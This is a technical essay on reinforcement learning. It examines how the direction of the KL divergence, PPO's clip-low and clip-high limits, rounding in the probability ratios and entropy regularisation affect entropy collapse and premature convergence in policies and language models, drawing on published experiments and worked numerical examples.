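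The benchmarks included four robot-control tasks with continuous actions and eight games and control tasks with discrete actions. Chan and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1 and a range of learning rates, with 30 runs for each combination. Neither direction was consistently better. Where they differed, forward KL did slightly better, as on Pendulum, where it was less sensitive to the temperature. Temperature and learning rate mattered much more than the direction, and the best temperature varied by task.

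Chan and colleagues suggest that the action values in these benchmarks mostly have a single peak. A Gaussian can fit such a target reasonably well, so the two projections give nearly the same policy. This explanation is plausible for the continuous tasks, though they did not count the peaks. It is unnecessary for the discrete tasks, because a softmax policy can match its target regardless of how many peaks there are.

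Sampling also made mode-covering harder in the continuous tasks. The forward-KL agents could not sample from the target, so they drew 128 actions from their own policy and weighted each by the ratio of target to policy. An action the policy never draws gets no weight. If the policy gives a good region a probability of 0.1%, all 128 samples will miss it 88% of the time. In theory, the forward-KL penalty for missing a peak has no upper limit, but this estimate often leaves the penalty out.

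The benchmark results are for reward, so the policies may still have differed in entropy. Still, the experiments together suggest that the KL direction affects randomness when a simple policy is fitted to a complicated target, and has little effect when the policy is a softmax over a short list of actions. Many PPO agents, including those that play Atari games, have softmax policies like this.

### When a policy cannot reach its target

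A language model also picks from a finite list at each step, but its policy over whole answers is less flexible than that suggests. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines what happens when a model cannot represent its ideal target. It uses the usual setup, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a reverse-KL reference penalty. This penalty makes training equivalent to a reverse projection, so the direction could matter here.

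As β goes to zero, the target approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. It is closer to the reference model, measured by KL(π || π_ref), than any other policy that is always correct. It is as varied as the reference model's correct answers, so a language model that reached it would not have collapsed.

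An autoregressive model, which generates an answer one token at a time, may be unable to reach it. To reproduce the filtered model exactly, it must know at each token how likely every continuation is to end in a correct answer. Memorising one correct answer is far easier. Dymetman argues that a small β then favours memorisation, because the difference between two policies' scores is

(difference in accuracy) − β × (difference in KL from the reference model)

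With a small enough β, any gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of variety. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible answers, the first three of them correct. The reference model gives them probabilities of (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25), so the filtered model is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). One candidate policy stays close to the filtered model and is correct 93% of the time. The other puts 88% of its probability on the third answer and is correct 98% of the time. Their KLs from the reference model are 0.44 and 1.22, so the concentrated policy scores higher once β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. The filtered model would score higher than both if the policy could represent it.

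Dymetman then trained a small model on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of the 27 sequences. The restricted policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, without direct access to the first. The reference model, which has no such restriction, produces valid sequences about 35% of the time. Training used exact gradients, with no sampling noise.

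| β | Probability of the most likely sequence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 2.52 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 99.3% | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 0.04 |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0, so the trained policy is far more deterministic than its target at small β. Fitting the same restricted policy to the filtered model with forward KL avoids the collapse, but the resulting policy's outputs are valid only about 39% of the time, hardly better than the reference model's. As with the two independent switches, reverse KL leads to fewer mistakes but less variety than forward KL.

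The restriction explains only part of the collapse. At β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by repeating the first token. Those three sequences hold about 51% of the filtered model's probability, so a policy that produced only them, in the same proportions as the filtered model, would have a reverse KL of about −ln 0.51, or 0.67. A policy that produced only 000, which holds about 33%, would have a reverse KL of about 1.1. The reverse projection therefore favours keeping all three, even as β goes to zero. The final collapse from three sequences to one must come from the path that gradient ascent took.

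Dymetman found further evidence for this using a policy without the restriction. It could represent the filtered model exactly, but it still collapsed at small β because the early gradients drove it towards a single valid sequence before it could spread out. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Lowering β below 0.2 has little benefit here anyway, because at that value the ideal target is already valid about 99% of the time.

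### Tests on language models

Most experiments that swap the direction of a KL in language-model training change the penalty towards the reference model and leave PPO's projection unchanged. An exception, summarised by its co-author Dymetman, is the work of Kruszewski and colleagues, who trained models towards the filtered model using divergences ranging from forward to reverse KL. Divergences closer to forward KL gave more varied answers, and those closer to reverse KL gave more accurate ones.

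This is good evidence that the direction of a projection matters for language models, since the target stays fixed while the divergence changes. It does not show that the direction causes the collapse seen in PPO, because PPO's target, without an entropy bonus or a reference penalty, is the single best answer. The target here is the filtered model, which contains every correct answer, so a mass-covering divergence can spread probability across them.

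Li and colleagues changed the reference penalty in *The Choice of Divergence*. Before training, they sampled several answers to each question from the reference model and separated the questions it had mastered from the rest. On the unmastered questions, they trained the policy with PPO's clipped objective and no KL penalty. On the mastered ones, they dropped the reward and trained the policy only to stay close to the reference model, using either forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL.

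They tested the method on mathematics and database queries, using Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It beat GRPO both in single-attempt accuracy and in the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Models trained with a reverse KL penalty tended to use one style of solution, while those trained with forward KL used several. On tasks unlike the training data, models trained with a reverse KL penalty did worse than those trained with no penalty.

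These results support a forward penalty over a reverse one, but the method differs from GRPO in more than the direction of the KL, since it also applies the penalty to some questions and the reward to others. Li and colleagues estimate the forward KL from one stored answer per mastered question, and they keep only questions whose stored answer is correct. Minimising that loss amounts to supervised training on the model's own correct answers. For any single question, the loss is lowest when the model always gives the stored answer, so the variety it protects must come from the range of answers across questions.

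The success of the Jensen–Shannon version also weakens the case that direction itself matters. That divergence has the same value when its two arguments are swapped, and it never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. Dropping a mode therefore incurs only a finite penalty, as it does under reverse KL. Both versions give the model regular practice on questions it could already answer, which is how Li and colleagues describe the benefit. Several of their comparison models were trained without any KL penalty and still lost the ability to find some answers, so a reverse penalty cannot be the only cause of the loss.

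Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also blame reverse KL in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, and propose a method called DMPO. It keeps GRPO's objective and reverse KL penalty, and adds a term that matches the policy to a target distribution within each group of sampled answers. The target gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(R/τ). DMPO scored higher than GRPO on optimisation puzzles such as route planning, which have many valid solutions but few near-optimal ones.

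| Test | GRPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Solution quality, text puzzles | 40.1% | 43.9% |
| Solution quality, visual puzzles | 38.4% | 43.1% |

The paper also reports gains of 2.0% in mathematics and 2.3% on other tasks outside the training domain. The new term is the average squared difference between the two sets of probabilities, though the paper presents it as an approximation to forward KL. Swapping the two distributions doesn't change the squared differences, so the term has no direction. The guarantee that it covers every mode in the group holds because a small squared error forces all the probabilities to be close, much as a small KL does in either direction.

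DMPO can also miss a collapse. It compares answers by their average log-probability per token, to avoid penalizing long answers. Suppose two correct answers have 100 tokens each, with averages of −0.1 and −0.2. The model is about 22,000 times as likely to give the first, but DMPO computes their shares as 52.5% and 47.5%, almost the even split that is the target when rewards are equal. The target also covers only answers the model has just sampled. In a group of eight, an answer with a probability of 5% is absent about two thirds of the time, and the new term then does nothing to protect it. The higher scores are evidence that matching a spread-out target can help, but they are little evidence about which direction of the KL to use.

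In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, the reverse KL penalty gave better results in mathematics than the forward one. *MIRO* (2025), a paper on image generation, cites GX-Chen and colleagues as proving that a penalty in either direction causes collapse by construction. This somewhat overstates their result, which depends on common settings such as a small β.

These findings are compatible because the experiments use the penalty for different purposes. A forward penalty keeps a model closer to the reference model's full range of behavior. This helps when the measure is the number of distinct solutions or the retention of old skills, but it can hurt when the reference model gives many poor answers.

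### Forgetting and supervised training

Although reverse KL is mode-seeking, it can preserve more old skills than supervised training does. Supervised training minimises a forward KL from the training examples to the model, so the model learns to copy whatever mixture of answers the examples contain. With a small reverse penalty, the target of reinforcement learning is instead the filtered model, which Dymetman proves is the closest fully correct policy to the reference model.

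In the earlier example, the reference model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.50, another 0.05, and wrong answers 0.45. The filtered model gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09, and its KL from the reference model is −ln 0.55, or 0.60. A supervised model that perfectly copies a teacher's examples, all of which use the rarer answer, is also always correct, but its KL from the reference model is −ln 0.05, or 3.0. This larger change on the new task is likely to disturb more of what the model learned before, though KL on one task is only an indirect measure of forgetting.

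The advantage comes more from the target than from the direction. If the supervised examples were the reference model's own correct answers, in their original proportions, the forward fit would also target the filtered model. Li and colleagues use such examples for questions the model has mastered, which may be why their forward penalty protects old skills when supervised training on a teacher's answers might not.

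In practice, reinforcement learning does not always reach the nearest correct policy. In experiments by Li and colleagues, models trained with a reverse KL penalty or no penalty could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training.

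## What PPO's clipping does to entropy

In experiments on language models, the usual PPO clipping settings lowered entropy faster than no clipping. If Ghosh and colleagues are right that PPO needs clipping because of its reversed projection, clipping should instead keep the policy random for longer. There is a good argument for expecting this, because an update that cannot move the policy far cannot remove much entropy, but PPO's clip does not reliably limit how far the policy moves.

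### The clipped objective, case by case

For each sampled action, PPO maximises

min[rA, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) A]

Here r is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function replaces any r outside the range from 1 − ε_low to 1 + ε_high with the nearest end of that range. PPO and GRPO normally use ε_low = ε_high = 0.2, so the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

| Advantage | Ratio r | Value of the objective | Effect of the gradient |
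|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.2 or less | rA | raises the action's probability |
| Positive | above 1.2 | 1.2A | none (clip-high) |
| Negative | 0.8 or more | rA | lowers the action's probability |
| Negative | below 0.8 | 0.8A | none (clip-low) |

Clip-high removes the incentive to make a good action more likely once its probability has risen by 20%. Clip-low does the same for making a poor action less likely once its probability has fallen by 20%.

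Taking the minimum matters when an action's probability has moved the wrong way. Suppose an action with an advantage of 0.2 has lost half its probability, so r is 0.5. The unclipped term is 0.10 and the clipped term is 0.16. PPO uses the smaller term, which still depends on r, so the gradient raises the action's probability again.

At the first step on a new batch, every ratio is 1, so neither clipping nor the direction of the KL has any effect until the second step.

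### How much entropy one update can remove

Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every ratio stays within its limits, then

(1 − ε_low) H(π_old) ≤ H(π_new) ≤ (1 + ε_high) H(π_old)

Their proof uses the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. A shorter proof uses the concavity of entropy, which means that a mixture of two distributions has at least the average of their entropies. If every action keeps at least 1 − ε_low of its old probability, the new policy is a mixture:

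π_new = (1 − ε_low) π_old + ε_low ρ

where ρ is the distribution of the remaining probability. Concavity then gives

H(π_new) ≥ (1 − ε_low) H(π_old) + ε_low H(ρ)

and H(ρ) is at least zero, which proves the lower bound. The upper bound follows from the same argument with the two policies swapped.

With the usual limits, one update can lower the entropy of the three-action example from 1.10 to no less than 0.88. The limits also restrict how soon the policy can become nearly deterministic. Starting from equal probabilities, the two inferior actions together hold two thirds of the probability and can lose at most a fifth of their current share in each update. This alone means the best action needs at least 19 updates to reach 0.99. Its own probability also cannot grow by more than 20% per update, which raises the minimum to 20. A full PPO update without clipping can reach 0.99 in one step at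 τ = 0.01.

Even this best case for clipping shows only a delay in entropy loss. The bound allows entropy to fall to about 1% of its initial value within 20 updates, which is a small part of most training runs. The upper bound also slows recovery, so a policy whose entropy has dropped to 0.05 needs at least 17 updates to get back to 1.0.

Clipping also doesn't necessarily change the policy that training converges to. *Non-Asymptotic Global Convergence of PPO-Clip* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studies a softmax policy that follows exact gradients of the clipped objective with a KL penalty towards a reference policy. With a forward KL penalty and suitable starting conditions, the paper proves that the policy converges to the best policy for the penalised reward. With a reverse KL penalty, it proves convergence to a stationary point, and fast convergence once the policy is close to the optimum.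 How random that optimum is depends on the reward and the penalty, not on the clip.

### Why the ratios leave the range

The entropy bound assumes that every ratio stays within its limits, but the clipped objective only removes the incentive to move a ratio past them. In the three-action example, the starting probabilities are equal, the advantages are (0.2, 0.1, −0.3), and the ratio limits are 0.8 and 1.2. The clipped objective reaches its maximum of 0.04 whenever the first two actions each have a probability of at least 0.4. Every policy that maximises it therefore gives the third action a probability of at most 0.2, which puts that action's ratio at 0.6 or less, below the lower limit.

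One of the maximising policies is (0.6, 0.4, 0), with ratios of 1.8, 1.2 and 0. Its entropy is 0.67, well below the 0.88 that the bound would guarantee.

An agent that takes very small steps along the exact gradient would stop at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), where the entropy is still 1.05. Even on this path, action 3 drops below its limit of 0.267. Its own gradient disappears below that limit, but the updates keep raising the probabilities of the other two actions, which lowers action 3's further. Larger steps can overshoot, and the objective provides no gradient to bring the policy back because it is flat across all the maximising policies.

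Clip-high also has no effect on an action whose probability is already above 1/1.2, or about 0.833, because a ratio of 1.2 would require a probability above 1. Once the best action in the example passes this point, only the deterministic policy maximises the clipped objective. From then on, the size and number of the gradient steps are the only limits on how far an update goes.

In *Simple Policy Optimization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how far the ratios drift in practice. They trained PPO agents on six simulated robot tasks and recorded the average of |r − 1| over each batch. The table gives the highest average reached during training, along with results for their own algorithm, Simple Policy Optimization (SPO).

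| Policy network | PPO | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 0.16 to 0.23 on four tasks, over 2,500 on two | 0.07 to 0.18 |
| 7 layers | 113 to 4,019 | 0.16 to 0.19 |

The larger figures show that the clip failed to contain the update, but a few enormous ratios can dominate an average like this, so most actions may not have moved that far. Xie and colleagues explain that actions whose ratios are outside the clipping range stop contributing to the gradient, while updates from other actions in the batch can push those ratios further out.

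SPO replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty:

rA − (|A| / 2ε)(r − 1)²

This expression peaks at r = 1 + ε for a positive advantage and at r = 1 − ε for a negative one. Beyond the peak, the gradient changes sign and pulls the ratio back toward it. In the three-action example, starting from equal probabilities, SPO's objective has a single maximum at about (0.382, 0.364, 0.255). Action 3's ratio there is 0.76, slightly below 1 − ε, because the three probabilities must sum to one.

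PPO earned more reward than SPO on three of the six tasks with the smaller networks. With the larger networks, PPO's reward fell on every task and SPO did better on all six. These results support using a limit that can pull the policy back, but the comparison measures only reward and ratios, so it doesn't show whether SPO's policies stay more random. SPO can still sharpen a policy over many updates, because each new batch starts from the policy the last update produced.

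### Clipping and premature convergence

An agent can also settle on an inferior action when clipping works roughly as intended. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) built a task with a single state and 100 actions. Half the actions gave no reward, almost all the others gave about 0.5, and one gave 1 on average. PPO with clipping got stuck on the mediocre actions in about half its runs.

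A batch often contains only worthless and mediocre actions. The mediocre ones then have positive advantages, and PPO raises their probabilities by up to about 20%, which makes the best action less likely to appear in the next batch. This is the familiar sampling feedback, and the clip limits how fast it proceeds.

Hsu and colleagues found that cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 helped, but clipped PPO still failed in 15% of runs. They point out that standard benchmarks would not reveal this problem, because Atari games have only 3 to 18 actions.

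They compared clipped PPO with two versions that instead penalise the KL divergence between the old and new policies. One used KL(π_old || π_new), as Schulman and colleagues did, and the other used KL(π_new || π_old). Both penalised versions reliably found the best action when there were up to 100 actions. With 1,000 actions, they succeeded in about 30% of runs, and clipped PPO succeeded in fewer than 10%.

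The version with the new policy first did slightly better. Mei and colleagues had shown that a penalty of this kind turns the update into a reverse projection, so an agent using the mode-seeking direction without a clip avoided premature convergence better than one with a clip. This weakens the claim that PPO needs clipping because its projection is reversed. However, the target is different here. It is proportional to π_old exp(A/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty, so it stays close to the old policy when τ is large. The experiment shows that clipping is not the only way to prevent premature convergence under a reverse projection, and that it was not the best way in this task.

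The order of the two policies in the KL penalty made little difference overall. Hsu and colleagues estimate that the gradients of the two KL penalties differ by about half the average of (r − 1)² ∇ ln π(a|s). At a ratio of 1.2, the factor in front of ∇ ln π is only 0.02. On their robot benchmarks, the two KL divergences were almost perfectly correlated throughout training.

Another of their tests shows how a nearly deterministic policy can make clipping fail. The action was a single number, and the reward peaked near −0.9 and was only noise outside the interval from −1.0 to −0.8. A Gaussian policy trained with clipping soon found the peak and narrowed around it, but at about the tenth iteration it drifted away and its reward dropped.

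The reason is the gradient of a Gaussian's log-probability with respect to its mean, (a − μ)/σ². As the standard deviation σ shrinks, one sampled action in the tail can produce a very large step. The clip acts only after a ratio has left its range, so it cannot limit the step that moves the ratio out. With a KL penalty, the same step creates a large gradient in the opposite direction, which can bring the policy back before the agent collects new data. The KL-penalised version did better on this task, as did a policy using a Beta distribution, which weights the sampled actions more evenly.

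### The opposite effects of clip-low and clip-high

In language models, the two halves of the clip have opposite effects on entropy. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* by treating the clip as a change to the advantages. Clip-high sets a positive advantage to zero when the ratio exceeds its upper limit, and clip-low sets a negative advantage to zero when the ratio is below its lower limit. They then put the modified advantages into the covariance formula for entropy.

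The three-action example illustrates the effect when the agent has come to prefer the second-best action. Its action probabilities are then (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), and the corresponding advantages are (0.115, 0.015, −0.385).

- Action 1 is rare and good. Making it more likely would raise entropy, but clip-high removes its gradient once its probability passes 0.06.
- Action 3 is rare and poor. Making it less likely would lower entropy, but clip-low removes its gradient once its probability drops below 0.04.
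- Action 2 is common. Even if its probability rises to 1, its ratio is only 1.11, so clip-high never affects it.

Clip-high thus limits how fast the best action's probability can grow, while still letting the common action's probability approach 1. If the ratio stays within its limit, action 1 needs at least 13 updates to grow from 5% to 50%.

With the natural policy gradient, the sign of each effect depends on −ln π(a) − H, where a is the action the clip affects. This expression is positive when π(a) is below e^(−H), and raising the probability of such an action raises entropy. In this example, e^(−H) is about 0.67, and both rare actions have probabilities below that. If all actions are equally likely, the expression is zero for every action, and neither half of the clip has a first-order effect on entropy.

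This result agrees with the entropy bound, in which ε_low limits how far entropy can fall and ε_high limits how far it can rise. The bound gives the largest possible change in each direction, while Park and colleagues describe which changes the clip usually blocks.

Their proof requires one action to dominate. For an ordinary policy gradient step with a small step size and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the most likely token must have a probability of at least about 98.7%. Probabilities this high are common in language models. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics, the most likely token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. But the model is least certain at the remaining positions, which probably account for most of its entropy. The theorem also considers a single sampled action and a policy with separate logits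 in every state, so whether the result holds for a real model has to be tested by experiment.

### Training on random rewards

The effect of clipping is easier to see when the reward carries no information. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems but rewarded each answer by a coin flip. Advantages are then unrelated to the model's choices, so to first order the average unclipped update leaves entropy unchanged.

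Entropy fell with the usual limits of 0.2 and rose when the researchers removed clip-high but kept clip-low. Changing either limit separately moved entropy in the predicted direction. Entropy also fell under symmetric clipping in Llama and OLMo models, with other random reward distributions, and with a small reference penalty (β = 0.001).

None of the three main explanations for determinism accounts for this pattern. Every answer has the same expected reward, so the objective does not favour a deterministic policy. The target exp(Q/τ) gives all answers equal probability, so completing the projection in either KL direction would make the policy more random. Sampling noise could contribute to the fall in entropy, as it did in Huang and colleagues' self-distillation runs, but it cannot explain why entropy rose without clip-high.

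The researchers also repeated the experiment with an untrained network of the same design, whose random weights made its token probabilities nearly equal. They tightened the clipping limits to 0.02 because clipping almost never occurred at 0.2. Over 30 passes through the data, entropy varied by less than 0.0001. This supports the claim that the effect requires a dominant token, since its direction comes from the shape of a trained model's probabilities.

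### One update with four kinds of clipping

This theory, like the covariance formula, assumes simple gradient steps, not the AdamW optimiser that developers usually use. Park and colleagues therefore tested clipping under AdamW, using Qwen2.5-3B and real rewards.

They made one update on a batch, then copied the model, optimiser state and data order, and made the next update in four ways: with no clipping, with clip-low only, with clip-high only, and with both. They then measured each model's entropy on the same text. They repeated this for 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch, covering almost 400,000 tokens.

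| Clipping in the second update | Entropy compared with no clipping |
|---|---|
| Clip-low only | +0.00054 |
| Clip-high only | −0.00157 |
| Both | −0.00094 |

Both effects have the predicted signs, and clip-high's is stronger. Each difference is small, but it comes from a single update, and training involves hundreds or thousands. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that ordinary clipping protects a language model from collapse, because the four models differed only in clipping, and the one with both halves of the clip ended with less entropy than the one with neither.

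### Removing half of the clip

In full training runs with real rewards, entropy was again higher without clip-high and lower without clip-low. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each setting and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct (pass@32) and the average accuracy of a single attempt.

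| Clipping | pass@32 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves, limits of 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No clip-high | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| No clip-low | 50.2% | 35.6% |

Without clip-high, the model found a correct answer to more problems within 32 attempts (pass@32) and was about as accurate on a single attempt, as one would expect if its answers were more varied. The gain was largest on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, where pass@32 rose from 26.3% to 38.2%. On the easier MATH500 benchmark, pass@32 fell slightly, though results there varied widely between runs. The average gain of 5 points is encouraging but not conclusive, because each setting had only three runs and the standard deviations were nearly 3 points.

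When clip-high was removed, entropy rose in the random-reward experiment but still fell with real rewards, though more slowly. Clip-high is therefore only one cause of the collapse. Park and colleagues attribute the remaining decline to the reward, which teaches the model to avoid incorrect lines of reasoning.

Too strong a clip-low can make entropy rise out of control. In 15 runs with different clipping limits, this happened at all three values of ε_high when ε_low was 0.1, but not when ε_low was 0.15. Across the runs, higher entropy went with higher pass@32 but had no clear relationship with average accuracy.

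Jin and colleagues compared a different set of limits on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including runs with no clipping. Their results, from highest entropy to lowest, were:

| Setting | ε_low | ε_high | Entropy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser upper limit | 0.2 | 0.28 | rose |
| No clipping | none | none | fell less than in the runs below |
| Tighter lower limit | 0.12 | 0.2 | fell less than with the usual limits |
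| Usual limits | 0.2 | 0.2 | collapsed |
| Looser lower limit | 0.28 | 0.2 | collapsed most severely |

We would expect this order because clip-low and clip-high have opposite effects on entropy. Loosening the upper limit weakens clip-high, which lowers entropy, and keeps clip-low, which raises it. Without clipping, both effects disappear, and since clip-high normally has the stronger effect, entropy stays higher than with the usual limits.

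The unclipped runs also did well on the tests, with the second-highest mathematics scores among these settings, both for average accuracy and for the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts. Jin and colleagues conclude that training can remain stable without clipping if the agent makes few updates on each batch. But Schulman and colleagues reused each batch many times, and their simulated robots performed very badly without a limit. An agent may well need clipping to keep its performance from collapsing, even if clipping does nothing to preserve its entropy.

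### Wider and adaptive upper limits

The looser upper limit of 0.28 comes from DAPO, a variant of GRPO for language models. In one update, a token with a probability of 1% can reach 1.28% instead of 1.2%, and this small difference adds up over many updates. If the ratios stay within their limits, a rare token needs at least 10 updates to become ten times as likely under DAPO, compared with 13 under the usual limit.

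Petrenko and colleagues explain DAPO's effect through the entropy bound, which allows entropy to rise by 28% in one update but to fall by only 20%. This explanation is incomplete, because a bound on the largest possible change does not determine the typical change. Park and colleagues complete it by identifying the tokens that are no longer clipped under the wider limit, which are mostly rare tokens with positive advantages.

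A fixed upper limit can also be too loose. In some of Petrenko and colleagues' runs, DAPO's entropy rose uncontrollably. They therefore propose ADAPO, which keeps ε_low at 0.2 and adjusts ε_high between 0.2 and 0.32, raising it by 5% when entropy is below its initial level and lowering it by 5% when entropy is above. ADAPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than DAPO on their tasks. Adjusting ε_high can therefore limit entropy as well as prevent its collapse.

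Another variant, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), clips whole responses by keeping the geometric mean of each response's token ratios between 0.9997 and 1.0004. A long response can still change a great deal within these limits, because small changes multiply across its tokens. Petrenko and colleagues calculate that GSPO is stricter than DAPO only for responses shorter than about 600 tokens. GSPO's upper limit is slightly looser than its lower one, and in their experiments GSPO retained considerably more entropy than GRPO.

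### Rounding errors in the ratios

The limits that a developer chooses may differ from the ones that take effect. Common training software rounds a model's outputs to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with low precision, before computing the ratio. PPO then works with

r_observed = exp(rounded ln π_new − rounded ln π_old)

Petrenko and colleagues prove that r_observed is too high on average. The rounding errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, but because of the exponential, a positive error raises r_observed more than a negative error of the same size lowers it. This bias makes good actions reach the upper limit too early and poor actions reach the lower limit too late. This resembles training with a tighter ε_high and a looser ε_low, the combination that lowers entropy most.

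But the average bias is very small. For a token with a probability of about 5%, neighbouring bfloat16 values of the log-probability are 0.0156 apart, so the formula in the proof gives an average bias of 0.002%. An individual ratio can be off by as much as 1.6%, enough to move a token across a limit, but these errors go in both directions.

The measurements showed the predicted imbalance, with more tokens above the upper limit and fewer below the lower one after rounding. Rounding changed the outcome of clipping for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. A bias of 0.002% seems too small to fully explain this imbalance, so the theorem may describe only part of what happens.

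When Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B with DAPO on AppWorld, entropy collapsed despite DAPO's wider upper clipping limit. Entropy rose rapidly after they stopped rounding the outputs and switched training to float16, a more precise 16-bit format. Because they made both changes together, the result does not show how much of the reversal was due to the ratios alone. Rounding the outputs made no measurable difference to RLOO, which has no ratios to clip. Petrenko and colleagues suggest that some earlier reports of entropy collapse may reflect numerical errors of this kind rather than the algorithms themselves.

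## When determinism is a failure, and what entropy regularisation changes

When the agent can see the full state, some deterministic policy is optimal, so low entropy is not a fault in itself. In the three-action example, always taking action 1 is optimal and always taking action 2 is not, but both policies have zero entropy. Determinism is a failure if the policy becomes deterministic before the agent has found the best action, or if developers want variety in the answers, which expected reward does not measure.

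### How a nearly deterministic policy stalls

REINFORCE's improvement step gains the variance of the rewards divided by their mean, which is why Ghosh and colleagues warn that deterministic policies stall learning. This is their Proposition 5, and it follows from averaging the reward R over the target, Rπ_old/J, where J is the old policy's average reward:

Σ R × (R π_old / J) = (average of R²) / J = J + Var(R) / J

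If the policy and the environment are both nearly deterministic, every trajectory earns about the same, and the gain is close to zero.

Suppose the agent in the three-action example has settled too early on action 2, with probabilities (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). It earns 0.897 on average and could earn 1.0, but a full improvement step gains only 0.0019. About 93% of the variance in reward comes from the poor third action, so the agent mostly learns to avoid it. Once the policy reaches (0.01, 0.99, 0), the next step gains only 0.0001. Starting from (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), action 1 needs 44 full steps to overtake action 2.

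A policy of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) also gains little from an improvement step (0.0026), but it has only 0.006 left to gain. We therefore cannot tell from low variance whether an agent has finished learning or is stuck.

Randomness in the environment does not solve the problem. It makes rewards vary even under a deterministic policy, but the target then favours trajectories with lucky outcomes, which the agent cannot control. Ghosh and colleagues note that in a random environment the policy may be unable to reach this target even if it can freely set the action probabilities in each state.

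Proposition 5 does not apply to PPO's target, exp(Q/τ), which does not depend on the old policy. A completed PPO projection would leave the corner immediately. But PPO takes small gradient steps, and the gradient for each logit, π(a)A(a), shrinks toward zero near any deterministic policy. The full gradient vector is about 25 times shorter at (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) than at equal probabilities. As in the earlier example of a policy that prefers action 2, the best action becomes less likely at first.

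In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) ran almost the same example, with rewards of (1.0, 0.9, 0.1) and exact gradients. Starting from (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. Starting from (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), it first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to escape.

The delay is roughly inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability. With only actions 1 and 2 left in the three-action example, the exact gradient takes about 540 units of time to raise action 1 from 1% to 50%, and about 5,100 units if it starts at 0.1%. The delay can be far longer in problems with many states. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) notes that the softmax policy gradient eventually reaches the optimum under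 suitable conditions, but can take exponential time or longer to get reasonably close.

### What an entropy term changes

Adding τH(π) to the objective changes the gradient for each logit from π(a)A(a) to

π(a) [A(a) − τ(ln π(a) + H(π))]

The entropy term raises the logits of rare actions and lowers those of common ones. At (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) with τ = 0.1, it reverses the update. Action 1's logit now rises by 0.0055 per unit step, and action 2's falls by 0.0060. Action 3 no longer has to disappear before the policy starts to recover.

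The usual explanation for this benefit is that a more random agent explores more. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, tested whether entropy also helps when exploration plays no part. They used a 5-by-5 grid with a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another, and computed the gradient exactly, so the agent did not have to discover anything by sampling. About 25% of random starting policies still ended at the worse reward, but none did when they added an entropy term that shrank during training.

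To see why, they moved the parameters a small distance in a random direction and then in the opposite direction. The difference between the two changes in reward measures the slope, and their sum measures the curvature. The reward was almost flat around the inferior solution, and none of the sampled directions improved it. With the entropy term, many directions improved the objective. A valley of poor policies lay on the straight line between the inferior and optimal solutions. When the objective included entropy and the policy was more random, a smoother path replaced the valley.

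The 25% failure rate does not contradict the proof that softmax policy gradient reaches the optimum. The proof assumes unlimited time and that training sometimes starts in each state, whereas this agent trained for a limited time and always started in the same corner.

On simulated robots, the benefit of entropy depended on the task. Ahmed and colleagues gave each robot a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation, which sets its entropy directly. On Hopper and Walker, the more random policies learned faster and ended with average rewards 2 to 8 times those of policies with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best learning rate was ten times larger at a standard deviation of 1 than at 0.1. On HalfCheetah, all the policies ended with similar rewards. The researchers turned off the randomness when scoring the robots, so an agent can benefit from entropy in training and still act deterministically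 afterwards.

### Faster convergence to a different policy

Mei and colleagues show that an entropy term also changes the rate of convergence. When an agent follows the exact gradient in continuous time, its objective rises at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. Let δ be the shortfall from the optimum. Near a deterministic optimum, the gradient's length is roughly proportional to δ, so

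dδ/dt = −cδ², which gives δ ≈ 1/(ct)

With an entropy term, the length is at least proportional to √δ, so

dδ/dt ≤ −cδ, which makes δ shrink exponentially

Mei and colleagues prove both rates. They also prove that the unregularised agent's shortfall cannot shrink faster than order 1/t, because it eventually stays above Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards.

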